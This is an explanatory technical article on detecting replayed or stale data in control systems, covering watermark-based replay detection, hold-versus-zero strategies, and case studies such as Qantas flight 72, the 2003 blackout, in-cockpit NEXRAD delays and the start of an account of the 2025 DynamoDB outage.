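The detector raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold. P is the normal covariance of the residuals, so with one sensor, g is the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by its normal variance. For m sensors in normal operation, g averages m × T.

During a replay, the filter keeps correcting itself towards the recorded measurements. In many systems any initial mismatch fades and the residuals return to normal, after which the test detects the attack no more often than it gives false alarms. In the others the mismatch grows without limit, and this test is enough to detect the attack. Whether the mismatch fades depends on a matrix 𝒜 that combines the process, the controller and the filter.

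#### The watermark and its cost

In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed that the controller add a small random signal to its commands and keep it secret. Engineers now call this signal a watermark. Genuine measurements contain the response to the current watermark, while a recording contains the response to an old one. The filter knows the current watermark and includes its effect in every prediction, so a replay leaves larger residuals. In the formulas that Liu and colleagues give, the average of g rises under replay from mT to

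mT + 2T × tr(Cᵀ P⁻¹ C U)

where C relates the state of the process to the measurements and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. U measures how much variation the watermark builds up in the predictions, and it solves U − BQBᵀ = 𝒜U𝒜ᵀ, where Q is the covariance of the watermark and B describes how commands move the process. The factor of 2 is there because the old and the new watermark both add to the mismatch.

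Random commands make control worse. If J is the average cost of deviations from the target and of control effort, the watermark adds

ΔJ = tr[(V + BᵀSB) Q]

where V is the price put on control effort and S the long-run price of a deviation. Both the cost and the rise in g are proportional to Q, so a designer can't get more of one without more of the other. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, describe this as improving detection "by conceding control performance". When there are several actuators, the best choice under these formulas varies them all together in one fixed combination.

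Detecting replay quickly with a watermark can raise J substantially, as a small example shows. A single quantity stays where it is unless a command or a random disturbance moves it, and the disturbance variance, the sensor noise variance and both cost weights are 1. Without a watermark, J is 2.24. A watermark with variance 0.1 raises J by 12%, but under replay the average contribution of each sample to g rises only from 1 to 1.08, so the total takes about 3,000 samples to stand out by three standard deviations. Increasing the watermark variance to 1 cuts the wait to about 30 samples but more than doubles J.

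A watermark can also reveal ordinary failures, since a frozen sensor or a held value doesn't respond to it either. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) proposes running two tests side by side to tell faults from attacks. In its simulated sensor fault, the residual test raised an alarm but a test for correlation with the watermark did not, because the watermark was still present in the measurements. That would work for a sensor with a constant offset, but a frozen sensor loses the watermark just as a replay does, so a flatline test would have to separate those two.

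#### Later answers to its limits

The original scheme assumes an adversary who only replays data. According to Liu and colleagues, *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*, by Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, found that the scheme fails against a stronger adversary who also learns how the physical system behaves. The paper's remedy was to use several watermarks. Satchidanandan and Kumar's dynamic watermarking tests directly whether the residuals are related to the secret signal. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) credits it with theoretical proofs that it detects attacks that exploit knowledge of the system. The early proofs covered linear systems in which the controller can measure the full state, but real plants often meet neither condition.

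Other methods disturb the process less. *Detection and Isolation of Replay Attacks through Sensor Watermarking* (Ferrari and Teixeira, 2017) puts the watermark on the measurements instead of the commands. A filter at each sensor alters the signal, and a matching filter at the controller restores it, so control is unaffected when there is no attack. This protects only the path between the two filters, because a frozen sensor's output would still receive a valid watermark. *Time Constant* (2024) delays commands, by 5 or 35 seconds in its examples, and looks for the effect of the delay in the measured response. The delay must be short enough to keep a process such as a water tank between its high and low limits.

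Newer designs extend watermarking to nonlinear systems. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) gives a method for choosing the watermark's strength in these systems. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) studied a camera-guided robot arm, for which nobody has equations that predict the next image. They trained a neural network to predict a compact summary of each image from the previous summary and the watermarked command. A second learned program adjusted the watermark's strength as the evidence of an attack changed.

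Parameshwaran and colleagues tested the system in simulation, on a robot arm that had to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm. With the watermark, the system detected 29 of 30 replays after they began, with a median delay of 1.23 s. In the remaining run, it had already raised an alarm before the replay started. Without the watermark it detected none of the 30, which is good evidence that detection depended on the watermark and not on the neural network alone. However, the system also gave false alarms in 6 of 30 runs without an attack, and a robot that stopped needlessly in one task out of five would be hard to use. The method has yet to be tested on a physical robot, where delays in the sensors and motors would make the prediction harder.

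## What should a controller do when it knows its data are stale?

A controller that has detected a stale value still has to send its next command, often within a fraction of a second. Engineers choose its response in advance, usually from six options:

| Response | What the controller does | When it is safest |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keeps using the last good reading or command | The gap is much shorter than the validity limit |
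| Apply a neutral command | Sets the actuator to a preset position | The process settles without further correction |
| Estimate | Calculates the present value from a model and other live readings | The model is accurate and the estimate's uncertainty stays within tolerance |
| Run in a reduced mode | Switches off the functions that need the missing input | The remaining functions don't depend on it |
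| Hand over to a person | Passes control to an operator | The operator has independent information, enough time and recent practice |
| Stop | Shuts the process down | The stopped state is safe, and the controller can reach it without the missing reading |

A controller that knows its data are stale can hold either its last reading or its last command. If it holds the reading, an integral term can keep opening a valve, whereas holding the command leaves the valve where it is. If the controller switches to a neutral command instead, that command may need to be nonzero. For example, if a tank needs its inlet valve 28% open to balance the outflow, closing the valve will eventually empty the tank.

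Many systems combine these responses. PX4 is an open-source drone autopilot, and its manual page *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* covers the case where the position estimate becomes too poor while a pilot has radio control. The autopilot switches to a mode that still holds altitude or, if it has no height estimate either, to one that only stabilizes the drone. When several failures call for different responses, PX4 takes the most severe, so it lands the drone if one failure calls for landing and another for flying home.

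Handing control to a person works badly when that person rarely practises the task. According to a 1992 entry in NASA's lessons-learned database, Space Shuttle crews should not have been given procedures that software could have handled, because errors become more likely when crews seldom use a procedure.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and even a standard emergency response can be wrong for the situation. In 1975 an accidental command started a Viking spacecraft's emergency sequence on the launch pad. The sequence enabled the thrusters, which fired to counter the Earth's rotation and wasted much of the gas needed to control the spacecraft's orientation.

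### Holding or zeroing a lost command

The choice between holding and a neutral command can be stated precisely in mathematical terms when a controller sends commands over an unreliable link. If a command doesn't arrive, a simple actuator can apply zero or repeat the previous command. Imer, Yuksel and Basar justify zero as the action that uses the least control energy. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, suggested that researchers had used zero mainly because it simplified the equations, and compared the two rules directly.

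His simplest plant has one quantity, x, its deviation from the target:

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k)

Here k counts time steps, u is the command the actuator applies, and a determines how an uncorrected deviation changes. It grows by 20% per step when a = 1.2, so the plant is unstable, and shrinks by 1% per step when a = 0.99. The controller measures x exactly and sends the command L·x, where L is a fixed gain. Each command is lost with probability ν, independently of the others.

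Schenato's measure of performance is the expected total cost

J = E[Σ (W·x² + U·u²)]

which charges W for deviation and U for control effort. For each rule he derived the gain that minimizes J, so the comparison is between each rule at its best. The examples below start from x = 1, with W = 1.

#### An unstable plant with free control effort

Let a = 1.2 and U = 0, and suppose half the commands get lost. Under the zero rule the best gain is −1.2, because a command that arrives then removes the whole deviation in one step: 1.2 × 1 − 1.2 = 0. The total cost is

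J = 1 / (1 − νa²) = 1 / (1 − 0.5 × 1.44) ≈ 3.57

The same gain would work badly under the hold rule. If the next command got lost, the actuator would apply −1.2 again and push a deviation of zero to −1.2. The controller has to act more gently to allow for such repeats, and its best gain is only −0.375. The cost is

J = (1 − ν²a²) / (1 − νa²)² = 0.64 / 0.0784 ≈ 8.16

so holding costs more than twice as much.

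#### A stable plant with expensive control effort

Now let a = 0.99 and U = 100, with half the commands still getting lost. Large corrections carry a heavy penalty, and the deviation fades slowly by itself, so a long series of small pushes is best. Holding suits this well because it spreads each correction over two steps on average. The penalty for effort is U·u², so two pushes of size 1 incur half the penalty of a single push of size 2. Solving Schenato's equations gives a cost of 10.39 for holding and 13.07 for zeroing.

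These examples differ in both stability and the price of effort. Varying them separately, with the same equations, shows that stability alone doesn't decide the result:

| Plant | Price of effort, U | Commands lost | Cost of zeroing | Cost of holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, a = 0.99 | 0 | 50% | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Stable, a = 0.99 | 100 | 50% | 13.07 | 10.39 |
| Unstable, a = 1.2 | 0 | 50% | 3.57 | 8.16 |
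| Unstable, a = 1.2 | 100 | 50% | 163 | 100 |
| Unstable, a = 1.2 | 100 | 68% | 2,170 | 4,220 |

If control effort is not penalized, applying zero input when a command is lost performs better for both plants than holding the last command. If effort is heavily penalized, holding performs better until losses become so frequent that the actuator often repeats one command many times and overshoots. Neither rule can stabilize the unstable plant above a loss rate of 1/a², or 69.4%, where a is the factor by which the plant's state grows at each step without control.

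Schenato's model leaves out bursts of losses, which are common on real links and would probably hurt holding more, and its plant has no new disturbances after the start. Because J measures average performance, a rule with a low J could still cause an occasional dangerous swing. *Two Schemes of Data Dropout Compensation for LQG* (Gao et al., 2015) extended the comparison to links that lose measurements as well as commands.

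An actuator with some memory can do better than either rule. Schenato describes controllers that send a series of future commands in each message. If the next message doesn't arrive, the actuator applies the command planned for that moment. This requires more computing and more network capacity.

### Qantas flight 72: a hold that ended badly

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. The movement threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that it injured at least 119 of the 315 people aboard, 12 of them seriously.

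The original fault was corrupt data, not stale data. One of the aircraft's three air data units was sending brief false values, or spikes, and marking them as valid. Its processor had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. The case belongs here because the flight computers responded by holding an earlier value.

The computers normally averaged the angles of attack from units 1 and 2, and limited how fast the result could change. They also compared all three units. As the ATSB reconstructs it, the software handled the spikes before the first pitch-down as follows:

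1. A spike from unit 1 differed too much from the median of the three values. The software stored the last good angle, 2.3 degrees, and used it for 1.2 seconds.
2. The spike ended within a second. A separate rule would have rejected unit 1 for the rest of the flight, but only after a deviation of more than one second.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were up, the software took one new average of units 1 and 2. It didn't compare this value with the third unit's or limit its rate of change.
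4. Another spike, of 50.6 degrees, was present at that moment. Averaging it with the correct 2.3 degrees from unit 2 gave about 26 degrees.

The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall. They moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees to push the nose down, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilots' sidesticks had no effect. The spike lasted at least 0.4 seconds. After it ended, the limit on the rate of change, which was a safeguard against sudden errors, kept the false angle from falling back immediately.

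The held angle stayed accurate because the aircraft was cruising steadily. The software failed because it treated the end of the hold as evidence that the data had recovered. Airbus had set 1.2 seconds as the longest the aircraft could use an old angle during rapid manoeuvres, so the software needed a new one after that. It could have tested the new angle the same way it tested the one that started the hold, and used units 2 and 3 if unit 1 failed again.

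Airbus had a sound reason for adding the hold. Sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage, so flying slightly sideways can make both wrong. On a test flight in December 1991, both were temporarily wrong, and an earlier version of the software rejected the correct sensor on the left. The hold gave such disagreements time to pass, but it also let unit 1 remain in use while sending one short spike after another.

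After the accident, Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold. The ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes new software that looks for oscillation in each unit's angle and rejects a faulty unit for the rest of the flight. The flaw caused two pitch-downs on this flight, the second less severe, but it is not known to have affected any other flight in over 28 million flight hours. The case is therefore a much stronger argument for checking the value used when a hold ends than against short holds in general.

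### Old points that shut a building down

Stopping too readily causes different problems. In I/NET, a building-control system, a "point" is a value such as the outdoor temperature, which one controller may fetch from another over the network. According to Schneider Electric, the system marks a fetched point "old" if a request for an update gets no response for two scan intervals. It also marks a point old if the reading is outside the sensor's limits.

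Schneider Electric's support article *Indirect Points going Old and causing system shutdown* explains that any control that refers to an out-of-range value goes out of range too. On a network with communication problems, a few missed updates of the outdoor temperature can therefore shut equipment down. Unlike on the Royal Majesty, the warning reaches the controller, but shutting down is an excessive response because the outdoor temperature hardly changes in the time it takes to miss two scans.

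The article's remedy is to create a second point, "OAT_mirror" (OAT stands for outdoor air temperature), and have the control logic read it instead of the original. Each scan sets the mirror to the average of its own value and the original's. While the original is good, this halves the difference between them, so a gap of 8 °C falls to 0.25 °C after five scans. When the original goes old, the averaging function ignores it and the mirror keeps its current value.

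This stops the unnecessary shutdowns but lets the controller hold the last value indefinitely. If the connection fails on a mild afternoon and stays down overnight, the heating could still be responding to the afternoon's temperature during a frost. A time limit would fix this. If the heating can tolerate an error of 3 °C and the outdoor temperature changes by at most 6 °C per hour, the mirrored value is usable for half an hour. After that, the controller could assume a cold night and keep the frost protection on. Schneider Electric also links to instructions for setting an alarm on points with old data, which would give staff time to repair the connection.

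### How long may a system run without valid data?

NASA's guidance on software design accepts several responses to invalid data. Software may ignore a bad reading from a non-critical temperature sensor, but a navigation system may do better to estimate the missing value. The guidance also lists reusing the previous value and switching to a redundant source. Whatever the response, NASA requires an analysis of how long the software should continue without valid data from each component, "in light of safety concerns".

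The answer has to come from a hazard analysis, which works out how a system could cause harm and how quickly, because the sensor's specifications contain neither fact. A simple version of the calculation is

permitted time = (distance to the hazard / fastest credible rate) − time needed to reach a safe state

Suppose a tank was 85% full at the last good reading and can fill by 30% of its volume per hour with the inlet valve fully open. It could overflow in 30 minutes. If detecting the fault takes 5 minutes and closing the valve takes another 5, the software may continue for 20 minutes after detection. An engineer who used the normal rate of change, say 2% per hour, would allow more than seven hours. The limit might be longer for a tank of drinking water than for a petrol tank with the same gauge, because an overflow would do less harm.

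Many timeouts are not derived from an analysis of the hazard. I/NET's timeout is two scan intervals, so changing the scan rate changes the timeout even though the hazard stays the same. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* describes a user-set timeout for a lost data link, and one available response is to do nothing. This flexibility makes sense for software that flies many kinds of drone, but it leaves the analysis to the user.

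A hazard analysis can also fail because its list of failures is incomplete. In its safety assessment for the A330 and A340, Airbus recognized that an erroneous angle of attack could cause an unwanted pitch-down. It identified one way this could happen, wrong data from two units at once, and estimated the probability at less than one in a billion per flight hour. It missed that two well-timed spikes from a single unit could have the same effect. The estimate for two units relied on failure analyses from the units' makers, and these probably didn't cover ice in the sensors outside the units. In 2014, two frozen sensors caused an unwanted pitch-down on the A321 from Bilbao.

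#### Letting uncertainty set the limit

An estimator can calculate its own time limit as it runs. PX4 uses a Kalman filter, which tracks the uncertainty of its estimates as well as the estimates themselves. When satellite positions stop, the filter continues from the drone's motion sensors, and its uncertainty grows. In a simplified case with independent errors, the standard deviation σ of the position after t seconds is given by

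σ(t)² = σ₀² + (σᵥ·t)² + (½·σ_b·t²)²

where σ₀ is the initial uncertainty in position, σᵥ that in speed, and σ_b that in the accelerometer's constant error. PX4's documentation gives 0.8 m and 0.2 m/s as typical position and speed uncertainties for a standard satellite receiver. With σ_b at an assumed 0.05 m/s², σ reaches 3 m after 9.4 seconds. If that is the most the flight can tolerate, the autopilot must have a safe fallback in operation by then.

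Doubling the tolerance to 6 m extends the time to only 14.4 seconds because the last term grows quickly. If a drone loses its satellite signals when σ is already 2.5 m, σ reaches 3 m in 6.5 seconds. A designer using a fixed timeout would have to either ignore this difference or always assume the worst starting point.

An estimator's calculated uncertainty includes only the errors that its model accounts for. On the Royal Majesty, an uncertainty based on the speed log and gyrocompass alone would have been far too small, because it would have left out the sideways drift. An estimator therefore also needs a maximum running time that doesn't depend on its calculated uncertainty.

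### Returning to live data

The controller also needs a rule for when valid data seem to return, as Qantas flight 72 showed. PX4 offers two settings for satellite positions. In the automatic setting, the estimator resets to the satellite position if it has no other source of horizontal position, which corrects accumulated drift but could move the estimate to a false position. In the dead-reckoning setting, it resumes using satellite data only if they are close enough to its own estimate. This protects against false signals, but after a long gap the estimate may have drifted so far that the software rejects a correct satellite position.

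The system being controlled may also have changed during the gap. The manual for Cleanflight, another drone program, warns that when the radio signal returns, the aircraft immediately responds to the current position of the pilot's control sticks. The drone may have landed by then with its motors off, and the software doesn't detect that it is on the ground, so the propellers could start spinning next to someone who has come to pick it up.

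## How should displays and alarms show people that data are old?

An operator who takes over from a controller needs to know which readings still describe the process, and the screen may not show this. A tank level that has stayed at 50% for an hour could come from a steady tank or a dead gauge. Other parts of the display can hide the problem, because the clock advances, the page redraws every second and a paper chart keeps rolling even when no new measurements arrive.

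Showing the age of the data would help, provided the age is counted from the time of measurement. Some pilots fly with a weather display that counts age from a later moment.

### The age on a cockpit weather image

Pilots in the United States can receive images from NEXRAD, a network of ground-based weather radars, through a broadcast or a private satellite service. A service provider combines scans from several radar stations into one picture, called a mosaic, and the cockpit display shows an age with it. AOPA's *NTSB warns of in-cockpit weather delays*, from an association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains that this is the age of the mosaic and that the weather in the picture is always older.

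Some of the hidden delay arises while a scan travels to the provider and waits for the next mosaic. More can arise afterwards because, as Plane & Pilot's *When Using NEXRAD Can Be Dangerous* points out, a new mosaic doesn't necessarily contain new data from every station. The following times are invented, but they show how the delays add up:

| Time | What happens | Age on the display | Age of the storm data |
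|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | A radar station scans a storm | – | 0 min |
| 14:03 | The scan reaches the provider, which made its last mosaic at 14:02 | – | 3 min |
| 14:07 | The provider makes the next mosaic, which includes the scan | – | 7 min |
| 14:08 | The mosaic appears in the cockpit | 1 min | 8 min |
| 14:12 | The provider makes another mosaic but has no newer scan from that station | 5 min | 12 min |
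| 14:13 | The second mosaic appears in the cockpit | 1 min | 13 min |

At 14:13 the displayed age falls back to one minute, although the pilot has received nothing new about the storm.

The NTSB (2012) warned pilots that in extreme cases the oldest data in a radar mosaic can exceed the displayed age by 15 to 20 minutes. It didn't believe such cases were typical, but it cited two fatal accidents with smaller differences. In one, on 19 December 2011, a Piper Cherokee Six broke up near Bryan, Texas, while its pilot was diverting to avoid bad weather. All five people aboard died. According to AOPA, the last three images probably displayed an age of one minute, although the conditions in them were six, seven and almost eight minutes old. The images probably also showed the aircraft staying clear of precipitation, but it flew into a developing rain shower. Plane & Pilot puts the largest gap between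 the images and real-time radar at 8 minutes 22 seconds.

The other accident killed the pilot and two flight nurses of a medical helicopter near Brownsville, Tennessee, on 25 March 2010. According to ATC Network's *NTSB issues safety alert to pilots on limitations of in-cockpit weather radar*, the display in both accidents showed an age of one minute when the information was up to five to eight minutes old.

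#### How far the storm has moved

A storm moving at 60 km/h travels 1 km per minute. A pilot who trusts a displayed age of one minute will expect the storm to be within 1 km of its position on the screen, but in images like those from Texas it could be 6 to 8 km away. In the NTSB's extreme case, it would be 15 to 20 km further along than the pilot expected. That error is about half the minimum distance of 20 nautical miles (37 km) that AOPA's Air Safety Institute recommends keeping from thunderstorms.

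Storms develop as well as move, and both changes make a radar image less accurate. The Texas shower was still developing, and a pilot can't correct for a storm that hadn't formed when the radar scanned the area.

The manual for the Texas pilot's GPS device recommended using the images for "long-range planning purposes only", and the validity limit shows why. A pilot choosing between two distant routes might tolerate an error of 40 km in the storm's position, so if the storm is moving at 60 km/h, a 40-minute-old image is good enough. A pilot aiming for the middle of an 8 km gap between storms can tolerate only 4 km, so the limit is four minutes. The Texas images were already older than that when they arrived.

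In its alert, the NTSB asks pilots to allow for the delay, which is hard when they can't see how long it is. Providers could instead show separate scan times for different areas of each mosaic, or shade the areas with older data. This would be better than labelling the whole mosaic with the time of its oldest scan, because one slow station on the far side of the country would then make the whole picture look old.

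An age such as "8 min old" is easier for pilots to use than a clock time such as "14:00", which they have to subtract from the present time, sometimes after converting it from UTC. But if the display freezes, an age counter will keep showing "8 min old" as the data get older, while a clock time will still be correct.

### How pilots use the images

Pilots who know about the delay may still use the images too precisely. Aviation Week describes a crash near Bishop, Georgia, on 3 March 2020, nearly eight years after the NTSB first issued its alert. The pilot of a Piper Malibu told the controller that his assigned heading pointed into a build-up, and that he had a gap he could "go straight through". The controller warned him of moderate precipitation starting in about a mile and extending for about four miles. The aircraft crashed soon afterwards, killing the pilot and his two passengers.

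The line of storms was moving east at 25 knots, and the image could have been ten or more minutes old. In ten minutes the line would have moved about four nautical miles, roughly the depth of the precipitation the controller had described. The NTSB said the pilot had relied on outdated weather information, but did not say why he preferred the display to the controller's heading.

An Aviation Week writer found 13 accidents in the NTSB's database whose analysis mentioned NEXRAD. In several of them, a pilot had misinterpreted the display. The database leaves out the flights on which NEXRAD images kept pilots away from storms, so the count can't be read as an accident rate.

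In a 2004 FAA study, pilots spent more time looking at high-resolution weather images than at low-resolution ones. The researchers found that sharper images were likely to encourage pilots to continue, expecting to fly around or between storms. This is worrying because a sharp image can be just as old as a blurred one, and weather images stay valid for the shortest time when pilots use them to fly between storms.

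In a 2019 FAA study, pilots on average underestimated the visibility outside the window in a range of simulated conditions. Misjudging the conditions made them more likely to fly into cloud while navigating by sight. A pilot who judges the weather outside poorly is also less able to notice that the displayed image is wrong. A 2020 study in *Aerospace Medicine and Human Performance* found, in line with earlier work, that pilots struggled to interpret radar displays.

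Aviation Week gives no sample sizes for these studies, and none of the results it reports compares a fresh image with a delayed one. The results are evidence that pilots misread weather displays, but they don't measure how much of the misreading comes from delay. A direct test would show pilots the same storm in a simulator and vary only the true age of the image and how the display labels it.

### FirstEnergy, 14 August 2003

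A missing warning about old data can also mislead a whole control room. On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off power to an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. It started in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had been operating for nearly two hours without working alarms. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the sequence:

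| Time | What happened | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrived, and the alarm software stalled shortly afterwards | Apparently nobody |
| 14:20–14:25 | Several remote terminals in substations failed | IT staff, through an automatic page, and later the operators, by phone |
| 14:32 | The neighbouring utility AEP called about a line that had briefly tripped at 14:27 | An operator, who had no alarm for it and dismissed the report |
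| 14:41 | The main server failed, and its software moved to a backup | IT staff, through an automatic page |
| 14:54 | The backup failed too | IT staff, through an automatic page |
| 15:05 | The first of three major transmission lines tripped | Not the operators, who received no alarm |
| 15:08 | IT staff restarted the main server and believed they had fixed it | Nobody checked whether the alarms worked |
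| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more major lines tripped | Not the operators, at least through their alarms |
| 15:42 | An operator told IT staff about the alarm problem | Both groups |

IT staff first heard about the loss of alarms 88 minutes after the last alarm arrived. The report notes a 14:14 entry about the loss in one operator's log, but he may have written it later.

#### What the operators still saw

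For the first 40 minutes after FirstEnergy's alarms stopped working at 14:14, most of the measurements on the operators' screens were sound. The control system still collected valid data about the grid and sent them to neighbouring organizations, and the operators could still control equipment. But the grid has too many measurements for anybody to watch them all, so operators rely on alarms to know where to look. FirstEnergy's operators still took the lack of alarms as a sign that nothing important had changed.

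When both servers were down, a screen that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take as long as 59 seconds to do so. Operators often had to open one screen from another, so checking the grid by hand would have been very slow.

The failure was less obvious on the control-room wall charts, where the paper kept scrolling while the pens drew the last valid measurement as a straight line. The task force found no indication that any operator noticed. The flat lines were in plain view of trained people, which suggests that a trend chart alone is a weak safeguard against frozen data.

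#### Who received the warnings

The computers sent warnings to IT staff, who didn't tell the operators about the server failures. When several callers contradicted the operators' outdated picture of the grid, the operators relied on that picture and discounted the calls. AEP called three times between 14:35 and 15:45 about the same line. An operator checked AEP's report against the actual state of the circuit breakers only after AEP said that a line had tripped and stayed out of service.

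The restart at 15:08 didn't fix the alarm program. Diagnostic software missed the failure because, like a heartbeat, it confirmed that the program was running, not that it was processing alarms. Moving the program to the backup server hadn't helped either, because it moved in its stalled state. A test alarm would have exposed the fault in both cases. IT staff and operators discussed a full restart after 15:42, but by then the operators considered the grid too precarious to lose what remained of the control system.

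#### How much did the alarms matter?

NERC, the organization that oversees reliability in the North American grid, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a description of the cause in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). It traces the blackout to people's and organizations' decisions and failures to act. NERC has a point. The three lines tripped because trees had grown into them, and working alarms wouldn't have fixed the overgrowth. FirstEnergy's alarm software had also failed before, though in other ways, and its control system had no function to warn operators when the alarms failed.

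Leaving out the warning was a preventable decision, and probably an important one. With working alarms, the operators would have learned of the first line failure at 15:05, about an hour before the blackout. It's less certain that they would have used the hour well, since they also disregarded good information from their neighbours, though partly because they had no alarms to support it.

### What a display should do

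Four design rules would have helped in these cases:

| Rule | What the operator sees | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Show when the measurement was taken | "49%, measured at 03:05" | A time from the sensor, which every later device passes on |
| Change the look of an old value | A grey number, or one with a line through it | A validity limit for each value and a staleness monitor |
| Remove a value that is past its limit | A flag where the number used to be | A record of the last good value elsewhere |
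| Announce the loss of updates | A message or a sound | A monitor that doesn't depend on the equipment that failed |

Removing an old value prevents people from using it by mistake, but they may still need it, for example to work out how soon a tank could overflow. A good compromise is to clear the number from the main display and keep it, with its timestamp, in the history.

None of these rules exposes a stuck gauge that sends fresh timestamps, unless a flatline test or a model check has found it first.

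Official guidance supports parts of this list. The most detailed guidance is the *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, which US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff use to review control rooms. The 2020 edition recommends that the delay between sampling a signal and displaying it be "consistent with the user's task performance requirements", which is close to a validity limit.

The NRC recommends updating a number no more than once per second if people have to read it reliably, and two to five times per second if they use it to judge how fast something is changing on a real-time display. FirstEnergy's slowest screens, which updated once every 59 seconds, would have been far too slow for judging rates of change.

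Two of the NRC's maintenance guidelines address the gap between FirstEnergy's IT staff and its operators. Operators should receive an indication that testing or repairs are under way. If equipment keeps running in a degraded state while it awaits maintenance, maintenance staff and operators should receive its status and fault information. Reviewers are meant to apply these criteria with judgement, and the NRC may accept a design that departs from them. The NRC's guidance on degraded displays and controls has a reasonable basis in existing standards, empirical studies, operating experience and failures of digital equipment.

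The US Department of Transportation (DOT, 2013) advises placing cockpit failure flags in the location of the information they "reference or replace". A pilot who looks at the airspeed then also sees its failure flag. On the Royal Majesty, the warning was on a receiver behind the officer, who was watching the ship's position on another screen.

The FAA's *Electronic Flight Displays* (2014) covers cockpit displays more broadly and has an appendix on weather displays. But it is advisory, so manufacturers may satisfy the underlying regulations in other ways. It also applies only to transport-category aeroplanes, the class that includes airliners, and leaves out handheld devices. The two small Pipers and the medical helicopter in the weather accidents fell outside its scope, so stricter rules in it wouldn't have affected their pilots.

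### Too many markers and alarms

Every new marker or alarm draws operators' attention away from the others. The flatline test on 1,000 signals in the earlier example produced 230 false alarms a day, or about one every six minutes. If one signal a month really froze, operators would hear about 6,900 false alarms for every true one, and would probably ignore the true one as well.

The 2003 blackout offers some evidence that people miss warnings they have to search for or interpret. MISO, which coordinated grid reliability for FirstEnergy's area, received alarms when FirstEnergy's circuit breakers tripped, but its staff missed them. Each alarm identified only the breaker, so staff had to look up which line it belonged to, and sometimes needed a second look-up to connect the line with the part of the grid they were monitoring. They couldn't click on the alarm for details. At about 15:00, another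 MISO program, which calculates what would happen if more equipment failed, was also showing several hundred violations of operating limits.

This evidence comes from one control room on one afternoon. The task force describes the look-ups but does not say that the number of alarms overwhelmed the staff. The case supports better alarms at least as strongly as fewer alarms. An alarm that named the line and its importance would have taken no more space on the screen.

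The NRC's guidelines recommend limiting clutter by filling no more than half of a display, or a quarter if it consists largely of letters and numbers. They also recommend designing alarm sounds to avoid false alarms. Designers therefore can't solve the problem of old data by attaching a timestamp, a colour and a sound to every value.

#### Ranking by consequence

The best answer to this objection is to rank warnings by what the old value could cause and how soon. The NRC's guidelines have a separate section on alarm prioritization. For stale data, the permitted time calculated in the previous section can be used to rank the warnings. If a tank gauge freezes while a pump is filling the tank and the tank could overflow in 30 minutes, the operator needs an alarm immediately. If the same gauge freezes while all the valves are closed, showing the number in grey is enough until somebody opens a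 valve. The rank has to change with the state of the plant, because a fixed rank would be wrong in one of these cases.

Grouping can reduce the number of alarms further. If a communication link fails and 200 readings stop updating, the operator needs one alarm that identifies the link, while the 200 values can turn grey silently. Sounding a separate alarm for each reading would be accurate but would make the cause harder to find.

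Ranking messages by their consequences fails when the designer misjudges those consequences. For example, the "CHECK GW" message on the A320 that crashed near Perpignan might have ranked low because it mentioned only weight. Hiding low-ranked information is also risky because operators can't tell whether information is hidden or absent unless the screen indicates that a filter is on. A draft change to the FAA's *Electronic Flight Displays* clarifies what pilots' displays should keep when someone declutters them.

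A failure of the alarm system should rank above all other alarms, because every other warning depends on that system. Warning operators of this failure needn't add clutter, because a regular self-test, like the one suggested for the Boeing 787's monitor, can alert them only if it fails. With a test every five minutes, FirstEnergy's operators would have known about the failure by about 14:20, before AEP's first call and 45 minutes before the first major line tripped.

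## How do caches and delayed checks cause outages in cloud software?

In cloud software, programs make most routine changes without an operator, so a stale value can cause an outage before anyone sees it. Large online services keep the same information in many places. A cache is a copy that a program stores nearby because fetching the original every time would be slow. (AI agents reuse earlier tool results in a similar way.) A replica is a copy of a whole data store, kept on another machine or in another region and updated from the other copies. Both lag behind the latest change, usually by very little.

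Many services also run control programs that repeat a cycle engineers call reconciliation. The program reads the desired state, such as five web servers, compares it with the observed state, such as three running, and starts two more. This is a control loop that uses stored records instead of sensor readings. Repetition makes it robust, because the next cycle can usually correct a mistake in the last one. But if the observed state is old, every cycle may repeat the mistake, and sometimes a wrong correction destroys something that later cycles need, as happened at Amazon in October 2025.

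### The DynamoDB outage of 19–20 October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and many other AWS services depend on it. A program that wants to reach it first looks up its name in DNS, the internet's directory, which returns the numerical addresses of load balancers. These machines distribute requests among servers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that DynamoDB maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records per region, and that two kinds of program keep them current:

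- The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each of the service's endpoints (the names that customers connect to) and how much traffic each should get.
- DNS Enactors apply the plans in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three of them work independently in separate zones, so that updates continue if one fails.

Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then went through the endpoints in turn and retried whenever another Enactor was updating the same endpoint. This was normally quick, so the result of the check was still true when the Enactor finished. On the night of 19 October it wasn't:

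1. One Enactor ran into unusually long delays after its check and had to retry several endpoints.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
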